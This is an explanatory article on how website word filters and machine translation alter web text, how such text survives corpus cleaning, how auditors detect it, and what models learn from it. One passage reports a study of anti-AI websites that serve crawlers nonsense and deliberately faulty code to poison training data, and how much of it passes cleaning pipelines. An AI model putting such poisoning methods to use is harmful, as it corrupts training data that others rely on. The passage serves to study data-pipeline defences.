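Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on Common Crawl sentences that named a real person. Shutterstock's list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people from former colonies and related minorities, the figures were 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men. Part of the difference reflects the list's purpose, since the occupation removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor.

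The five most frequent matches were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Every sentence in the test named a person, so many of the matches for "dick" were presumably the name Dick. The most frequent matches for a second list, based on a collection of hate speech, included "married to".

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four filters on 72,659 sentences that at least one of them had flagged. Shutterstock's list flagged 76.8% of the mentions of transgender people in that set and 48.5% of the mentions of cisgender people. It also flagged 99.3% of mentions of Central Americans, but a rate so close to 100% may come from a small number of similar pages. The comparison leaves out every sentence that no filter flagged, so these rates don't show how much the list would remove from the web as a whole.

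Two students then judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. The students saw only single sentences. Stranisci and colleagues also chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so a random sample would probably give a lower figure.

All three studies tested corpus builders' filters directly, but none looked at word filters on forums. The studies are still relevant because people who write about sex education or same-sex relationships need words that are on the blocklists. If one health forum masks those words and another doesn't, C4's rule is more likely to keep pages from the forum that masks them. More of the training text on the subject would then be censored.

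The problem may be smaller in newer corpora. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues adopted several of C4's rules but don't include the word list among them, and they block adult sites by web address. It is hard to tell for commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones usually describe their filters vaguely or not at all.

### Near-copies

Deduplication can remove an altered page only if another copy exists. For example, someone might copy a 300-word post to a site without a filter before the original site's filter replaces one word in the middle. FineWeb's method compares overlapping five-word runs, and each version of the post has 296 of them. The replaced word changes five runs, so the two versions share 291 of 301 distinct runs and are 97% alike. FineWeb would keep one of the two at random.

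With nine widely spaced replacements, the posts share 251 of 341 runs, or 74%. FineWeb's program sorts each page's fingerprints into 14 groups of eight and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight fingerprints in any group match. The chance of this is 1 − (1 − 0.736<sup>8</sup>)<sup>14</sup>, or about 72%. In the other 28% of cases, both versions enter the corpus.

The early version of C4's code deleted only lines that were identical apart from capitals, so it kept both versions of a line if even one word had been replaced.

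Deduplication in FineWeb2 doesn't remove translations, because it compared pages only within each language. A Reddit thread and its French and Hindi translations would all remain, in different parts of the corpus.

### Quality scores and form

Some builders filter text by perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to a language model. CC-100, an open multilingual corpus, kept only text with low perplexity. Perplexity averages over the whole text, so one replaced word hardly affects it. Suppose a website changes "cat scan" to "dog scan", and "dog" is 20,000 times less likely than "cat" in that position. In a post of 300 tokens, perplexity rises by a factor of 20,000<sup>1/300</sup>, or about 3%, if the other words stay equally predictable. Any threshold that caught this would also discard a great deal of unaltered text.

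In *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues propose a much faster method. They look up how common each token is, calculate the average and spread for each document, and discard documents far from the usual values. This catches pages full of symbols or lists of names. It would probably catch a page of black squares, but not a post with one masked word. They note that it misses text with common words and normal grammar but no meaning.

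Some datasets are filtered with learned scores. For FineWeb-Edu, a selection from FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues trained a classifier on a language model's ratings of educational value from 0 to 5 and kept pages that scored at least 3. That left 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. The score measures educational value, not whether software has altered the text. Most forum chat would fail whether or not a website's filter had changed it, and a clear explanation of photosynthesis could pass even if a translation program had written it.

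The best evidence that cleaning pipelines filter pages by form more than content comes from *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from CISPA, a German research centre for information security. Some opponents of AI training run websites that serve crawlers endless pages of generated nonsense, or text and code with deliberate errors. The study traced what happened to such pages.

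They searched the FineWeb text from two crawls, more than 443 million documents, and found one nonsense page. FineWeb's language filter had scored it as English with 0.985 confidence, although it contains the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch". The two crawls had captured 36 pages from the same site, so FineWeb's pipeline removed nearly all of them. If the other pages scored as well as this one, the language filter can't have been what removed them.

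Zhang and colleagues ran code with deliberate errors through StarCoder2, a public pipeline. It kept 93.6% of that code, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. In a sample checked by hand, 66.5% of the code files were defective before cleaning, as were 65.2% of the files the pipeline kept.

Deliberately faulty prose fared worse in the full pipelines, but apparently not because of its errors. FineWeb's rules kept 13.0% of it, but only 0.3% of real technical documentation of similar length. The faulty prose averaged 1.21 on FineWeb-Edu's scale, compared with 1.14 for ordinary FineWeb pages. DCLM's quality classifier scored 42.6% of the faulty prose above the threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl.

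These results are also analogies, since no word filter was involved. Code is the closer analogy for replaced words, because a program with one wrong function name looks normal, as does a sentence with "dog" in place of "cat". The evidence for machine translation is direct, because Šuppa and colleagues found a Slovak content farm in FineWeb2 that had passed the language check, the quality rules and deduplication.

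## Running an audit: from suspicion to a tested rule

Standard cleaning leaves most rewritten text in a corpus, so an auditor has to search for it deliberately. A good audit ends with a rule that a computer can run on the next crawl, as well as a list of bad pages. The steps are:

1. Group the documents by host, because a word filter or translation system usually affects a whole host.
2. Collect candidates, such as odd strings, missing words and suspicious addresses.
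3. Compare a few of the suspect pages with their raw HTML or with another capture of the same page.
4. Write a selector, an executable rule that picks out the documents thought to share the defect.
5. Run the selector on the whole corpus to measure its prevalence, the share of documents it picks.
6. Have people label a blinded sample of those documents to measure the selector's precision, the share that really have the defect.
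7. Save the selector with its evidence, and run it again on the next crawl.

### Why random reading fails

Reading a few hundred random documents can't replace most of these steps, because it will probably miss a rare defect. If a defect affects 0.01% of a corpus, the chance that a random sample of 300 documents includes no affected documents is 0.9999<sup>300</sup>, or 97%.

| Share of documents affected | Expected number in a sample of 300 | Chance of seeing at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
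|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | almost 100% | 59 |
| 1% | 3 | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.03 | 3% | about 30,000 |

One case may not be enough to raise suspicion, because a reader who comes across a single "dog scan" will probably take it for a joke. The chance of finding two or more cases in the sample is about 1 in 2,300. Yet 0.01% of a corpus of 26.5 million documents is still about 2,600 documents.

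Larger samples help only if software reads them. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, criticise earlier studies of harmful text for examining small samples, such as one million web pages, which can miss rare clusters. A million pages should contain about 100 cases of a defect that affects 0.01% of them. But nobody can read that many pages, and a program will find those cases only if it is written to detect that defect.

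### Hosts and candidates

Grouping documents by host makes rare defects much easier to see. If all 2,600 affected documents come from one forum with 5,000 pages, a random sample of 300 pages from that forum should contain about 156 of them. Choosing which forum to read is difficult, since a large corpus can have hundreds of thousands of hosts.

An auditor can make some of that choice without reading any pages. Common Crawl lists the host of every captured page in its index, and Lindahl, its chief technology officer, describes a second index with statistics for each host in each crawl. His sample query finds Vatican websites with more than half of their pages in languages other than English. An auditor could use a similar query to find company sites that suddenly gained pages in many languages, since a translation system might have produced those pages.

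Candidates can also come from strings that earlier filters are known to produce, such as "medireview", or from non-words that recur on a single host. A filter that replaces words with other real words leaves neither of these signs, but if it removes a common word from a whole host, the word's absence is a clue.

### Testing for a missing word

Suppose an auditor suspects that a forum replaces "expression" with "statement", as Yahoo Mail once did. In this invented example, the corpus has 500,000 words from the forum. Ordinary English text contains "expression" 60 times per million words and "statement" 100 times.

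| Word | Expected in 500,000 words | Found |
|---|---|---|
| "expression" | 30 | 0 |
| "statement" | 50 | 80 |

The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count if a word occurs independently at a fixed average rate. When the expected count is λ, the probability of finding none is e<sup>−λ</sup>. Here λ is 30, so the probability is e<sup>−30</sup>, or about 9 in 10<sup>14</sup>. The 30 extra uses of "statement" match the 30 missing uses of "expression", as expected if a filter replaced "expression" with "statement".

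The Poisson calculation, however, makes it look much less likely than it is that a host would lack "expression" by chance, because it assumes that every host uses the word at the same rate. A genetics forum might use it hundreds of times per million words, and a fishing forum perhaps five times. The fishing forum would then have an expected count of 2.5 and an e<sup>−2.5</sup>, or 8%, chance of never using the word. If one host in 20 resembles the fishing forum, at least one host in about 240 will have no "expression" even without rewriting. An auditor who tested 10,000 hosts of this size would get about 40 false alarms.

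Words also occur in clusters. A single thread about regular expressions may contain "expression" many times. If the 30 expected uses would normally come from six threads with five uses each, finding none means only that six threads are missing, which has a probability of e<sup>−6</sup>, or about 1 in 400.

Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests*, showed that clustering can badly mislead a standard test. He compared 919 transcripts of Irish parliamentary debates from 2001–2010 with 925 from the previous decade. At the usual 5% threshold, the test found that about 40% of the 193,170 different words were significantly more frequent in one decade. He then split the transcripts into two groups at random 100 times, so that any differences between the groups were due to chance. The test should have flagged about 5% of the words each time, but it usually flagged many more.

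His solution is a permutation test, in which a program shuffles whole documents between the two groups many times and counts how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one. The test accounts for clustering, because a thread that uses a word ten times moves as one unit, but it doesn't account for topic. If an auditor compared a fishing forum with a genetics forum, the test would correctly show that they use "expression" at different rates, but that difference would not be evidence of a filter. Mildenberger recommends the test only for collections that are alike in everything except their word frequencies.

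The auditor therefore needs matched hosts, which are other forums in the same language, on the same subject and from the same years. Suppose "expression" appears between 18 and 44 times per 500,000 words in each of 19 matched forums, and never in the suspect forum. If nothing distinguished the suspect from the others, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of ranking last. That is much weaker evidence than 9 in 10<sup>14</sup>, but it is a fairer figure. The 1 in 20 figure still understates the evidence, because it ignores the gap between 18 and zero. If four of the matched forums also had no "expression", the auditor could drop the suspicion.

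Matched hosts also help judge the smaller clues. If a fifth of the missing uses followed "an", the suspect forum should contain "an statement" about six times, and the matched forums show how often people type that by mistake. If the filter ignores word boundaries, a thread about painting may contain "statementism".

The test is better for finding candidates than for proving anything. Checking 20,000 words on each of 10,000 hosts means 200 million comparisons, so a one-in-a-million result would turn up about 200 times by chance. Mildenberger suggests using significance only to filter the list, then ranking the remaining words by the size of the difference. He adds a small number to both counts to avoid dividing by zero. If "expression" never appears on the suspect forum but appears 30 times on a matched forum of the same size, adding one to both counts gives a ratio of 31.

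### Searching a whole corpus

Once an auditor has a suspicious string, a search tool can show where else it occurs. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's in My Big Data?*, built one tool for counting and another for searching, and used them on ten corpora with more than 35 terabytes of data. The counting tool reads every document and keeps running totals, such as the number of documents from each domain. Some totals, such as a count for every sequence of ten words, would need too much memory, so the tool stores a short fingerprint of each sequence instead. There is a small risk that two sequences have the same fingerprint and are counted together.

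They found that about half of the documents in two of the corpora, RedPajama and LAION-2B-en, were duplicates. The figure for a third, The Pile, was over 60%, largely because its builders had repeated some sources on purpose. C4 had no exact duplicates, but counting document lengths revealed groups of pages with exactly the same length. Many came from templates, such as telephone directory pages that differed only in the number. The researchers also checked four corpora for test questions from 82 evaluation datasets and found at least some from 15 of them.

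A row of ten question marks appears about nine million times in C4, and a row of ten hyphens 4.4 million times. Few of these are likely to be masked words, so an auditor shouldn't treat every row of symbols as a mask.

The precision of a selector can vary widely between corpora, so one that worked well on one corpus needs a new check on the next. Elazar and colleagues searched for email addresses and checked 100 matches by hand in each corpus. In C4, 99 were real addresses, compared with 43 in The Pile. Their pattern for IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers on a network, was right 56% of the time in C4 and 30% in RedPajama.

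For the 2025 FineWeb index, Altemir Marinas and colleagues used the same search software, Elasticsearch, to index newer data, 1.5 terabytes of FineWeb2 text in German, French, Italian and Swiss German. Most kinds of search took less than a fifth of a second on average, but searches that allow for misspellings averaged 3.5 seconds on the German text.

The index holds several versions of each text, and whether an auditor finds anything can depend on which version they search. The standard version reduces words to their stems and drops very common words. A search for "expression" would probably also return pages with "express", so the auditor could miss that "expression" never occurs. A search for "an statement" would become a search for "statement". The exact version avoids both problems, but its exact-word query accepts only one word at a time, so the auditor would have to search for "statement"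 and filter the results for "an statement".

A follow-up paper, *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025), covers 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train Apertus, an open Swiss language model.

Other tools search for exact strings using a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so a program can count them without reading the corpus. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes such indexes for four corpora with a total of five trillion tokens. Counting a phrase in one of these corpora took less than 20 milliseconds on average.

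The original infini-gram indexes tokens, which makes odd symbols awkward to search for. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) indexes raw bytes instead, so an auditor can search for five black squares as easily as for a word. The 46 terabytes it indexes include lightly processed text from three crawls in early 2025, as well as DCLM-baseline, a heavily cleaned corpus. Comparing how often "medireview" occurs per terabyte in each would give only a rough idea of how much of it cleaning removes, because the two sets of text come from different crawls.

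Not all of these tools are still public. *InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) reports that the public index for *What's in My Big Data?* has gone or that users must now host it themselves. Infini-gram's is the only public index of this size its authors know of. Their own system adds related search terms suggested by a language model, which raised the share of relevant documents it could find in one test from 69.6% to 85.0%. This helps more with finding a topic than with finding a filter, because a filter leaves exact strings. Infini-gram's combined searches are more useful for finding filters, because an auditor can search for "medireview" within a certain distance of "statement".

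### Checking the original page

Before writing a selector, the auditor should look at what the site sent. Each FineWeb record includes the page's address, the date of the crawl and the name of the archive file. Common Crawl's index adds the position and length of the capture within that file, so a program can download one page without the rest of the file. To retrieve many pages, Nagel (2025), in *Retrieving WARC Records from WET Corpus at Scale*, recommends uploading one list of addresses per crawl and matching it against the index. He has done this for up to ten million pages in a single query.

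The raw HTML can show where a placeholder came from, but rarely which word a filter replaced. To find that word, the auditor needs a capture from before the rule existed or a copy on another site. If a thread had "an expression of interest" in a 2019 capture and "an statement of interest" in a 2022 capture, with no sign that the author edited the post, a filter is by far the most likely cause.

Sometimes a quality filter has removed the unaltered copy from the corpus. Penedo and colleagues have published a version of FineWeb2 from after deduplication but before quality filtering, so an auditor can look for removed copies there.

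### From a pattern to a selector

For the forum in the example, the auditor could write a broad selector or a narrow one:

| Selector | Uses found | Uses the filter changed | Precision | Share of all changes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "statement" on this forum | 80 | 30 | 38% | 100% |
| "an statement" on this forum | 6 | 6 | 100% | 20% |

The narrow selector is better for showing that the filter exists. The broad one finds every changed word, but most of its matches are words that people typed themselves.

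The share of a corpus that a selector picks can be counted exactly, but it isn't the share that has the defect. If a selector picks 5% of a corpus and 74% of those documents are defective, it has found the defect in about 3.7% of the corpus, and it may miss other cases. One way to estimate the share it misses is to apply the suspected rule to pages from before the filter existed and count how many of the changed pages the selector fails to pick.

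Labelers should not know why each document is in the sample, and the sample should include random documents from the rest of the corpus for comparison. Twenty labels give only a rough estimate of precision. If 16 of 20 flagged documents are defective, the 95% confidence interval runs from 58% to 92%. About 60 labels would narrow it to roughly ten percentage points either way.

Blinded readers can miss a word filter's substitution when the replacement is a real word. A reader who sees "the committee issued a statement" can't tell whether the author originally wrote "expression" instead of "statement". Labels for these substitutions should come from comparing two captures of the page wherever possible, even though that restricts the sample to pages with a second capture.

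### The Slovak audit

Šuppa and colleagues carried out nearly this whole procedure on the Slovak part of FineWeb2, which has 26,470,482 documents from 351,844 hosts. They wanted to know whether an AI agent could find the defects and write the selectors, leaving people to check the results.

The agent was Claude Sonnet 5 with eleven tools for counting, searching and reading documents. It could run counts on the corpus without limit but read at most 300 documents per run. Its instructions did not list likely defects or mention Czech, the language most easily confused with Slovak. In three runs, costing between $2.21 and $2.84 each, it read 197, 180 and 173 documents and produced seven distinct selectors.

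The researchers then drew 358 documents that the agent had not read, and removed the addresses and any sign of why they had chosen each one. A native speaker labelled 255 of them, judging each document's language and whether it was usable as Slovak text. A document counted as defective if it was junk, mostly in another language, or an even mixture of Slovak and Czech.

| What the selector picks | Share of the corpus | Judged defective |
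|---|---|---|
| Pages on two free-hosting domains | 5.32% | 14 of 19 (.74) |
| Pages with three or more listed profanities | 0.39% | 16 of 19 (.84) |
| The same, except on Slovak and Czech domains | 0.36% | 10 of 12 (.83) |
| Sites whose addresses start with "slo." | 0.28% | 1 of 14 (.07) |
| Pages with more than five listed profanities | 0.20% | 20 of 20 (1.00) |
| Pages that three other language classifiers call Czech | 0.17% | 17 of 21 (.81) |
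| The same, without the free-hosting pages | 0.12% | 9 of 17 (.53) |
| Random documents, for comparison | | 2 of 25 (.08) |

Some selectors overlap, so the seven findings amount to four separate problems: a content farm, adult spam, Czech text and the "slo." sites. The labels support all but the last.

The content farm, which all three runs found, is the largest. It has 1,408,437 pages of text stitched together from unrelated fragments, often about money. Its pages are long, so they make up 12.3% of all the words in the corpus. FineWeb2's language classifier gave them an average score of 0.98, and none had near-duplicates. A stricter version of the usual filters, requiring higher language scores and fewer duplicates, would still have kept 86.6% of them.

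The Czech selectors show why a published accuracy figure can't replace labels. On a set of difficult Czech and Slovak sentences, all three classifiers agreed on the label "Czech" 257 times, and 256 of those labels were correct. Yet of 17 corpus documents from outside the content farm, the speaker found only nine defective. The benchmark's accuracy figure excludes sentences that are valid in both languages, but real web pages contain many of them. Some of the nine may also have been defective for reasons other than language.

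### Were the "slo." sites machine-translated?

The "slo." sites are the finding closest to website rewriting. The agent noticed that hundreds of apparently unrelated domains carried the same health and lifestyle articles, and their page addresses contained Russian words in Latin letters. It concluded that somebody had translated Russian articles into Slovak in bulk. But the native speaker judged only one of 14 pages defective, about the same rate as for random documents.

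The agent may still be right about the translation, because the labelling instructions counted "a decent translation" as good text and the speaker couldn't see the addresses, which were the main evidence. The speaker was labelling whether the text was usable Slovak, and judged that most of it was.

Šuppa and colleagues also changed the instructions partway through, clarifying that a fluent page is still junk if it exists only to carry links or advertising. Twelve of the 14 labels predate this clarification. To test for translation, they would need to find the Russian originals or ask the speaker specifically about signs of translation. Automatic detectors raise too many false alarms on single pages to show whether a page was translated.

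Many more pages could be involved. A fourth run, which used a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, and cost $8.17, flagged 903,273 pages on "sk." versions of foreign sites (3.4% of the corpus) as suspected machine translations. Nobody has labelled those pages.

### Did the agent beat a good sample?

Šuppa and colleagues also gave the same model 300 documents at a time, without tools, and asked it to propose selectors. They chose the documents at random, by lowest language score, by disagreement between language classifiers, or by number of near-duplicates. They counted a selector as validated if at least five of its documents had labels and at least half of those were defective.

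| Method | Validated selectors per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest language scores | 4 | $1.03 |
| Random documents | 2 | $1.22 |
| Classifiers disagree | 2 | $1.16 |
| Most near-duplicates | 2 | $1.06 |
| Agent (three runs) | 2, 3 and 3 | $2.21–$2.84 |

The sample with the lowest language scores produced four validated selectors for less than half the cost of the agent, whose best run produced three. The difference is small, though, and each sampling method was run only once. The sample and the agent were also tied until a late correction, when the researchers restored seven labels they had lost from their tables.

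Random sampling also found the content farm, as expected, since 300 random documents should include about 16 of its pages. An auditor with little money should therefore start with cheap samples. The agent's advantage was that it reported an exact prevalence for each selector and had checked which documents the selector picked wrongly. Someone using a sample would have to do that work afterwards.

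None of the four samples would help much in finding a word filter, because affected pages would appear in them about as often as in a random sample.

### What metadata can't show

The seven selectors can scan all 26.5 million documents in 0.7 seconds because they use only metadata, the facts stored alongside each document, such as its domain, language scores and number of listed profanities. Šuppa and colleagues estimate that having the same AI model classify every document would cost between $12,309 and $90,456, depending on how they count the overheads. This comparison slightly favors the selectors, since other programs had already processed every document to produce the metadata.

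Metadata selectors can't find a single replaced word. Take a page with the word "expression" and an otherwise identical copy with "statement":

| Metadata | Effect of the replacement |
|---|---|
| Domain and crawl date | None |
| Word count | None |
| Language scores | Almost none |
| Number of near-duplicates | Usually none |
| Number of listed profanities | None here; lower if a filter replaces a swear word |

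No rule based on these columns can reliably separate the two pages. A filter that removes swear words even makes a page look cleaner. Once an auditor has identified the forum from its text, a metadata rule can select the forum's pages, but that includes every page the filter left unchanged.

The agent in the Slovak audit had the text of only one document in 13. That is enough to find a content farm. But a sample that size from the 500,000-word forum would contain about 38,000 words, and "expression" would be expected to appear 2.3 times. There would be a 10% probability of finding none by chance, so the missing-word test would be useless. An auditor looking for replaced words needs all of a host's text.

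Corpus builders could make later searches much faster by counting a few more strings while their programs are already reading the text. The Slovak dataset has a column for listed profanities, and a column for black squares or "[email protected]" would work the same way. These counts would help find masks, placeholders and known non-words, but not a substitution that nobody has discovered yet.

### Saving the rule for the next crawl

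Šuppa and colleagues saved each selector as a small text file with a description, the measured prevalence, the human labels and the false positives to expect. A rule for the invented forum might look like this:

```
id: forum_expression_to_statement
selector: host = 'forum.example.org' AND text contains 'an statement'
found: 6 uses in 500,000 words
evidence: 2019 and 2022 captures of the same thread differ
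false positives: typing errors
status: candidate
```

A rule stays a "candidate" until human labels support it. The "slo." selector is still a candidate, so other people can see that it is suspected but not yet confirmed.

Each saved file also works as an alarm that goes off if the selector's prevalence in a new version of the corpus exceeds 1.2 times the original figure. For the content farm, the limit is about 6.4%. The limits suit a whole corpus better than a single crawl, because the prevalence of a defect changes over time. The farm hardly existed before 2022, reached 38.7% of one crawl in early 2023 and had fallen to 0.39% by the last crawl. All seven selectors exceeded their limits on their worst single crawls.

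A rule can also stop working without warning. The original FineWeb2 lacks some metadata that the audited version has, so five of the seven selectors can't run on it. The researchers' program reports these five as unmeasurable. If it reported zero matches instead, a user might conclude that the defects were gone. Forum rules can fail similarly, because an administrator can change the word list at any time. If "an statement" disappears from the next crawl, the forum may have removed the filter, or it may have started replacing "expression" with another word.

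## Judging what a model learns from rewritten text

An audit can show that certain forums replace "cat" with "dog", and that 2% of all uses of "cat" were on those forums, but not how often a model trained on the corpus will write "dog" by mistake. The rate of such mistakes depends mainly on whether the surrounding words let the model recognise text from those forums, and on how much of the text about a subject comes from them.

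### How a prediction mixes its sources

In pretraining, a program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model to make that token more probable. The program tries to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the corpus.

A model gets the lowest average loss by reproducing a filter's replacements at exactly the rate at which they occur. Suppose people typed "cat" after the same words in 100 places, and filters changed two of them to "dog". A model that gives "dog" a probability of 2% and "cat" 98% has an average loss of 0.098. If it gives "dog" only 0.1% and "cat" the rest, its loss rises to 0.139, because the slight improvement on the 98 unaltered sentences is outweighed by a much higher loss on the two altered ones.

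A model can do better still if the earlier words give some idea of where the text comes from. The best prediction is then an average over the possible sources:

```
P(altered) = P(filtered host | context) × P(altered | filtered host, context)
           + P(other host | context)    × P(altered | other host, context)
```

To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that filtered hosts always change the word and that nobody elsewhere uses the altered form in that position. The probability of the altered form is then the probability that the text comes from a filtered host. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it does are the starting odds of 2 to 98 multiplied by how many times more likely the clues are on filtered hosts than elsewhere.

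| Context | Odds of a filtered host | Probability of the altered form |
|---|---|---|
| No clues | 2 : 98 | 2% |
| Clues 50 times likelier on filtered hosts | 100 : 98 | about 50% |
| Clues 50 times likelier on other hosts | 2 : 4,900 | about 0.04% |

Two independent clues are enough to reach a factor of about 50 if each is seven times as likely on the filtered forums as elsewhere (7 × 7 = 49). A clue could be a local nickname, an unusual way of quoting earlier posts, or another of the filter's replacements. The model has to rely on such clues because extraction usually removes the host's name, though a corpus builder could put it back as a label.

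### When the altered word leaks into other text

In the third row of the table, the damage stays almost entirely within the forums' own style, because a text such as an encyclopedia article gives a model plenty of evidence that it isn't a forum post. A short question to a chatbot may give no such evidence, and the model then assigns the altered form its full 2% probability. The user will see that form about once in 50 uses of the word if the chatbot picks words in proportion to their probabilities, and never if it always picks the most probable word.

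Those errors should come in clumps. One altered word is strong evidence of a filtered host, so a model that tracks sources well should alter the later uses too. At an average error rate of 2%, about 2% of its texts that need the word 20 times would have the error throughout, and the rest would have none. A model that ignored sources would alter each use independently at the same average rate, so a third of its texts (1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>) would have at least one error.

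The 2% has to be the share among documents on the subject, which can be far higher than the share in the whole corpus. For example, in *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl, for long passages shared with news articles that the Chinese government had scripted or selected for an official app. They found matches in 1.64% of all documents, but in 3.28% to 23.98% of documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, depending on the name.

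If 24% of the uses of a word came from filtered hosts, the model would give the altered form a probability of 24% in a context with no clues. If the context had clues that were 50 times more likely on other hosts, the probability would still be about 0.6%, roughly 15 times the figure in the table. A small forum could account for that share of a word's uses if it is the main place where people discuss a rare disease or an old synthesizer.

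A single source can also make up a larger share of the training data in small languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a dataset of 118 million state media articles extracted from the FineWeb corpora. State media made up 17.8% of all the Uyghur web data. At that share, a model can hardly learn the source's style as a minority style, and the same applies to machine translation in languages where it supplies much of the web text.

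Copying also spreads the damage, because it separates the altered words from clues to their origin. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched were on known government or news sites. Similarly, once Yahoo Mail's replacement word "medireview" was in a university's course description, the page looked like any other course description and contained nothing that would help a model connect the word with email.

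### What happens to facts and word meanings

A filter that turns a word into a non-word splits the training text about one thing between two spellings. *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (2024) tested an extreme version, in which tokens had exact duplicates with the same meaning. Models learned to generalise across the duplicates but needed more text. They were about 17% less data-efficient when the whole vocabulary was duplicated, and the drop in efficiency was roughly proportional to the share of tokens with duplicates.

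At that rate, splitting 200 words in a vocabulary of 50,000 would reduce average performance by about 0.07%, too little to notice. The experiments trained models of about 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 1.2 billion tokens of English, so the figure may not hold for large models. The average also doesn't show the effect on rare facts. If the only page about a fourteenth-century guild uses the phrase "medireview guild", a model can use that page to answer a question about medieval guilds only if it has learned that "medireview" means "medieval". It will probably learn this from a thousand examples of "medireview", but probably not from three.

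Real-word substitution causes a different problem, because it merges two words. Mocha is both a kind of coffee and a port in Yemen. If Yahoo's rule ignored capitals, it would have turned "the port of Mocha" into "the port of espresso". A few hundred such sentences would hardly affect what a model learns about espresso, because the corpus has so many genuine sentences about it. But if the corpus mentioned the port only ten times and the filter changed six of those mentions, most of what the model read about the port would have the wrong name.

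Builders choose a tokenizer's vocabulary by counting which strings are common in a sample of text. A string that is common in that sample but rare in the training text gets its own token, but the model has almost no examples from which to learn what the token means. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a token for " practition", with a leading space. It also has tokens for " practitioner" and " practitioners", so the fragment is needed only for misspellings and odd forms such as "practitioning". The " practition" token occurs 13 times in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data.

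Another GPT-2 token, "?????-", occurs three times there. When prompted with that token alone, GPT-2 sometimes continued with an ordinary sentence and sometimes with rows of punctuation.

A filter's output could also become a token that gets hardly any training. If builders trained the tokenizer on raw web text with many rows of black squares, and their cleaning pipeline then removed most of those pages, a token for five black squares would rarely appear in the model's training data. "[email protected]" is less at risk because many examples of it survive cleaning. Replacing a word with another real word, such as "dog", doesn't create the problem because "dog" is a common token.

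### Models trained on translated text

Translation is the only kind of site-level rewriting that researchers have studied by pretraining models on altered text and comparing them with models trained on ordinary text. The researchers used translations made for their experiments or for a dataset, not translations that websites had published.

Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, trained models of 125 million parameters on English that Gemma 3 27B, another language model, had translated from 24 languages. Linguists use "translationese" for the traces that translation leaves in a text. For comparison, she trained models on the same amount of ordinary English from FineWeb. She then measured the models' perplexity (lower is better) on untranslated English. The table compares the English baseline with whichever of the 24 translated corpora did best on each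 test.

| Test text | English, 100 MB | Best translated, 100 MB | Gap | English, 1 GB | Best translated, 1 GB | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 29.1 | 38.2 | 32% | 15.3 | 21.0 | 37% |
| Travel guides | 24.1 | 25.9 | 8% | 15.6 | 16.9 | 8% |
| Textbooks | 19.1 | 20.1 | 5% | 12.7 | 14.2 | 12% |
| News | 18.4 | 19.4 | 6% | 11.8 | 13.3 | 13% |

Training on ten times as much text improved every model but didn't close the gap. In relative terms, the gap grew on three of the four tests and stayed the same on the fourth. The web-page comparison is the least fair, because the baseline's training text came from the same corpus as the test text.

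The results for grammar were similar. Kunz tested whether the models preferred the correct sentence in pairs that differed by one grammatical error. With 100 MB of text, models trained on translated and untranslated text were hard to tell apart, scoring about 63–68%. With 1 GB, the model trained on untranslated English scored about 76%. Among models trained on a full gigabyte of translated text, scores ranged from 69.0% for Javanese to 74.4% for Swedish. Models scored higher when the source language had a sentence structure like that of English. Translation quality predicted perplexity but not grammar scores.

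Models also predicted text translated from one language more easily if they had trained on translations from a similar language. The correlation was weak, at about −0.25, but it means that translated English differs recognisably depending on the source language. Such differences could help keep the damage confined, because a model needs them to tell translated text from the rest. Kunz's models didn't have to make that distinction, since each was trained only on translations.

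Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, came closer to testing a mixture of translated and native text. They translated English text into Indonesian and Tamil and trained models of 124 million to 774 million parameters on the translations. Larger models generally predicted native text better, so they weren't just memorising the translator's habits. Velasco and Roque then continued training the models on native text, using 1 billion tokens for Indonesian and 2.5 billion for Tamil. These models predicted native text better than models trained only on the same amount of native text. The Tamil models even predicted it better than models trained on 5 billion native tokens, although the translation system scored only 4.6 for Tamil on a standard 100-point quality scale, against 38.7 for Indonesian.

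So for a language with little text, a bad translation can be much better than nothing. Velasco and Roque found that the translated models also did about as well as native ones at judging the sentiment of a text and whether one sentence follows from another. They did much worse at recognising toxic language in Indonesian:

| Parameters | No pretraining | Translated text only | Translated, then native | Native text only |
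|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 41.3% | 42.5% | 47.6% | 52.6% |
| 355 million | 41.8% | 44.1% | 49.5% | 53.0% |
| 774 million | 41.0% | 45.2% | 48.3% | 54.7% |

At the smallest size, pretraining on translated text was hardly better than no pretraining. The smallest model was 10.1 points behind its counterpart pretrained on native text, and a model six times as large was still 9.5 points behind. Native text closed a third to three fifths of the gap.

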